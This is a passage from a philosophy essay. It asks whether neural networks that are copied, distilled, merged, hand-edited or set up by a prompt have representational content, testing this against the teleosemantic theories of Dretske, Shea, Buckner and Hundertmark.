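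Dretske would class these networks with the thermostat. A state in one of them may track how often the letter "x" has occurred, and it affects the output because the programmer wanted that count to matter. The fact that the state tracks the count explains its effect on the output only because the programmer knew that fact. Shea can be more lenient, since Landau and Keren include design among the sources of function that his theory allows. When researchers test a probe on such a network, they treat the programmer's intention as the right answer. Passing the test shows that the probe can recover what a programmer meant, which doesn't quite answer the question we ask about a trained network.

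### Networks that imitate other networks

Developers often use distillation, in which they train a smaller "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the teacher gives an echo a "cylinder" output of 0.9, the student is trained to give it 0.9 too, whether or not the echo came from a cylinder. The student learns by gradient descent, so it meets Dretske's requirement that learning take place in the system itself.

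A student can even end up with the teacher's exact weights. In case B, the trained unit had weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and its outputs matched the targets exactly. If we use those outputs as targets for a second unit that also starts at zero, it will get the same updates and end at the same weights, so the two units will differ only in where their targets came from.

The content of the student's states is harder to determine. When the teacher mistakes a rock for the cylinder, training pushes the student to make the same mistake, which suggests that the student's states track the teacher's classifications. As with human raters, those classifications must depend on whether the object is metal for us to say that training favored states that indicate metal.

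### Merged and hand-edited weights

To merge two networks, developers average their weights. This usually works only if both networks were fine-tuned from the same original, because otherwise a given hidden unit may do different jobs in each. In case B, training from one starting point led to weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and training from another led to 0.68 and 0.16. The averages, 0.44 and 0.28, also fit the training data perfectly, since 0.44 + 2 × 0.28 = 1. When the inputs conflict, with input 1 at +1 and input 2 at −2, the first unit's output is −0.6 and the second's is 0.36. The merged unit's output is −0.12, which has the same sign as the first's. No training step produced the value 0.44, but each parent's weight depends on what its input indicated. If a state gained its influence in the same way in both parents, it is reasonable to say the merged state keeps their content. If the parents'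 states had different contents, the merged network's past doesn't determine which one the merged state has.

With a hand-edited network, we have to judge each connection separately, because the unedited weights keep their training history. Suppose Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, and an engineer changes a few weights so that a model answers "Kraków" instead of "Warsaw". Another model might get the same weights by training on new texts. Both answers are true, but the edited model's answer depends on what the engineer knew.

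### States set up by a prompt

Two copies of a language model can also differ only in what they have just read. Suppose a prompt lists ten short texts labeled "dax" or "wug", where every "dax" text mentions an animal, and then gives an eleventh text without a label. The model may answer "dax" if the new text mentions an animal. Some state in its activations now connects animals with "dax", though "dax" may never have been used that way in its training data. The state disappears when the conversation ends.

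This resembles recruitment, because mentions of animals come to control the answer through their correlation with a label. But the weights don't change, and the model gets no feedback on its answers. Training shaped the general ability to continue a pattern, as with induction heads. Millikan's notion of a derived function fits this case well. If training gave a mechanism the function of adapting to the patterns in a text, the state it produces for "dax" can derive its own function from that one, and the model makes a mistake if it calls a text about a tractor "dax".

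The verdicts below are inferences from the accounts, and their defenders might dispute some of them.

| Case | Dretske | Garson or Shea | Statistical description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Content, if the copy continues the system that learned | The original's functions, on the same condition | Identical to the original |
| Guessed weights | No content | Garson: no function. Shea: perhaps, from the test it passed | Often less accurate, but open to the same probes |
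| Compiled | Only the programmer's meaning | Garson: no function without selection. Shea: a function from design | States match the steps of the program |
| Imitating | Content, perhaps about the teacher's verdicts | Functions from feedback, with the teacher as the standard | The student's own correlations, compared with the teacher's |
| Merged | Content where the parents agree | Functions where the parents agree | A new network to measure |
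| Hand-edited | Content, except in the edited connections | The same, unless Shea counts the edit as design | Changed weights and their effects |
| Set up by a prompt | Close to recruitment, but without reinforcement | Shea: perhaps a function derived from training | Activations that depend on the prompt |

### Content from future corrections

Some philosophers avoid these distinctions by defining content without reference to the past. Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske's account has trouble settling what a state is about while allowing for learners' frequent mistakes. Buckner proposes that a state is about whatever it would come to track better if the system revised it to correct errors.

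When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't show that her concept was about cats only. But she would predictably learn to exclude tigers, so Buckner concludes that her concept was already about cats when she made the mistake. The theory doesn't need the future to affect the present, because signs of error can be available at the time. A person who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack, and its silence is a sign of error.

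Buckner thinks this can settle disputes about animals. Ravens hide food more carefully when a rival is watching, but they might be responding only to the direction of the rival's gaze. In an experiment he helped design, ravens first learned to steal food by watching through a peephole where a person hid it. Later they hid food while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. When the peephole was open, they behaved as if a rival could see them, although there was no gaze to respond to. Buckner infers that the ravens' states had been about seeing all along, since the ravens could extend them to a new sign of seeing.

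On this view, Swampman would have content immediately, because he would correct his mistakes as we do. Buckner does not discuss the harder case of a network that no longer learns. The closest comparison is the frog, which he assumes will never stop snapping at pellets. He denies that the frog has this kind of content, though it may have a simpler kind. A frozen network will also repeat its mistakes forever, as the unit in case B did after input 2 reversed its sign.

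One could object that developers can always resume training, whereas nothing can teach the frog. But different training would correct the same state differently. More pretraining on outdated texts would push a model toward "Warsaw", and rewards from well-informed raters would push it toward "Kraków". If future training fixed content, two identical copies awaiting different training would already differ in content. Leaving out the past therefore doesn't guarantee that networks with the same weights have states with the same content. The sonar network has a further problem. It learned from supplied answers, and Buckner sets such learning aside because whoever supplies the answers has already decided what counts as correct. Pretraining fits his theory better because the model predicts its own next input.

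### Hundertmark's dilemma

Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, raises a general problem for theories that base content on functions but leave out history. His targets include Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay. Schroeder holds that a state represents a condition if the system would change the state whenever it failed to match that condition. For Nanay, content depends on whether carrying the information would help the organism survive and reproduce. Both theories rely on what a system is disposed to do, which depends on its circumstances.

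If a state's content depends on the system's actual circumstances, the content is too easy to lose. On Schroeder's theory, a blindfolded person's visual states would stop representing anything, because the visual system can't correct them to match the scene. On Nanay's theory, an animal in a sheltered enclosure where nothing it does affects its reproduction would lose the states that guide its actions.

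The alternative is to say that bad circumstances only hide the disposition. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic film is still soluble, because the film isn't part of the standard conditions for dissolving. But then something has to determine the standard conditions for a brain. Hundertmark argues that these are the conditions in which everything works as designed, and that for organisms, design refers to past selection. If so, the theory still depends on history.

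Hundertmark does not target Buckner, but Buckner's theory also relies on a disposition that depends on the surroundings, and he requires error correction to be "properly functioning". The dilemma is particularly clear for a frozen network. If its actual condition counts, it has no disposition to correct itself. If freezing only hides the disposition, as the film does for the sugar cube, we need a reason to treat training as the network's standard condition, even though its developers built it to run with fixed weights. The obvious reason is that training made the network what it is, but that reason appeals to its history again.

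Hundertmark thinks the most promising solution is to base content on what things of a given type do, rather than on each individual's dispositions. With animals, it is hard to say what belongs to a type without mentioning ancestry. With networks, we could count all files with the same weights as one type, so a trained network and its accidental duplicate would share their content by definition. But that type would include files that people use on real echoes, files that receive random inputs, and files that nobody ever runs. We would still have to say, without appealing to history or to the users' purposes, which of these cases sets the standard for error.
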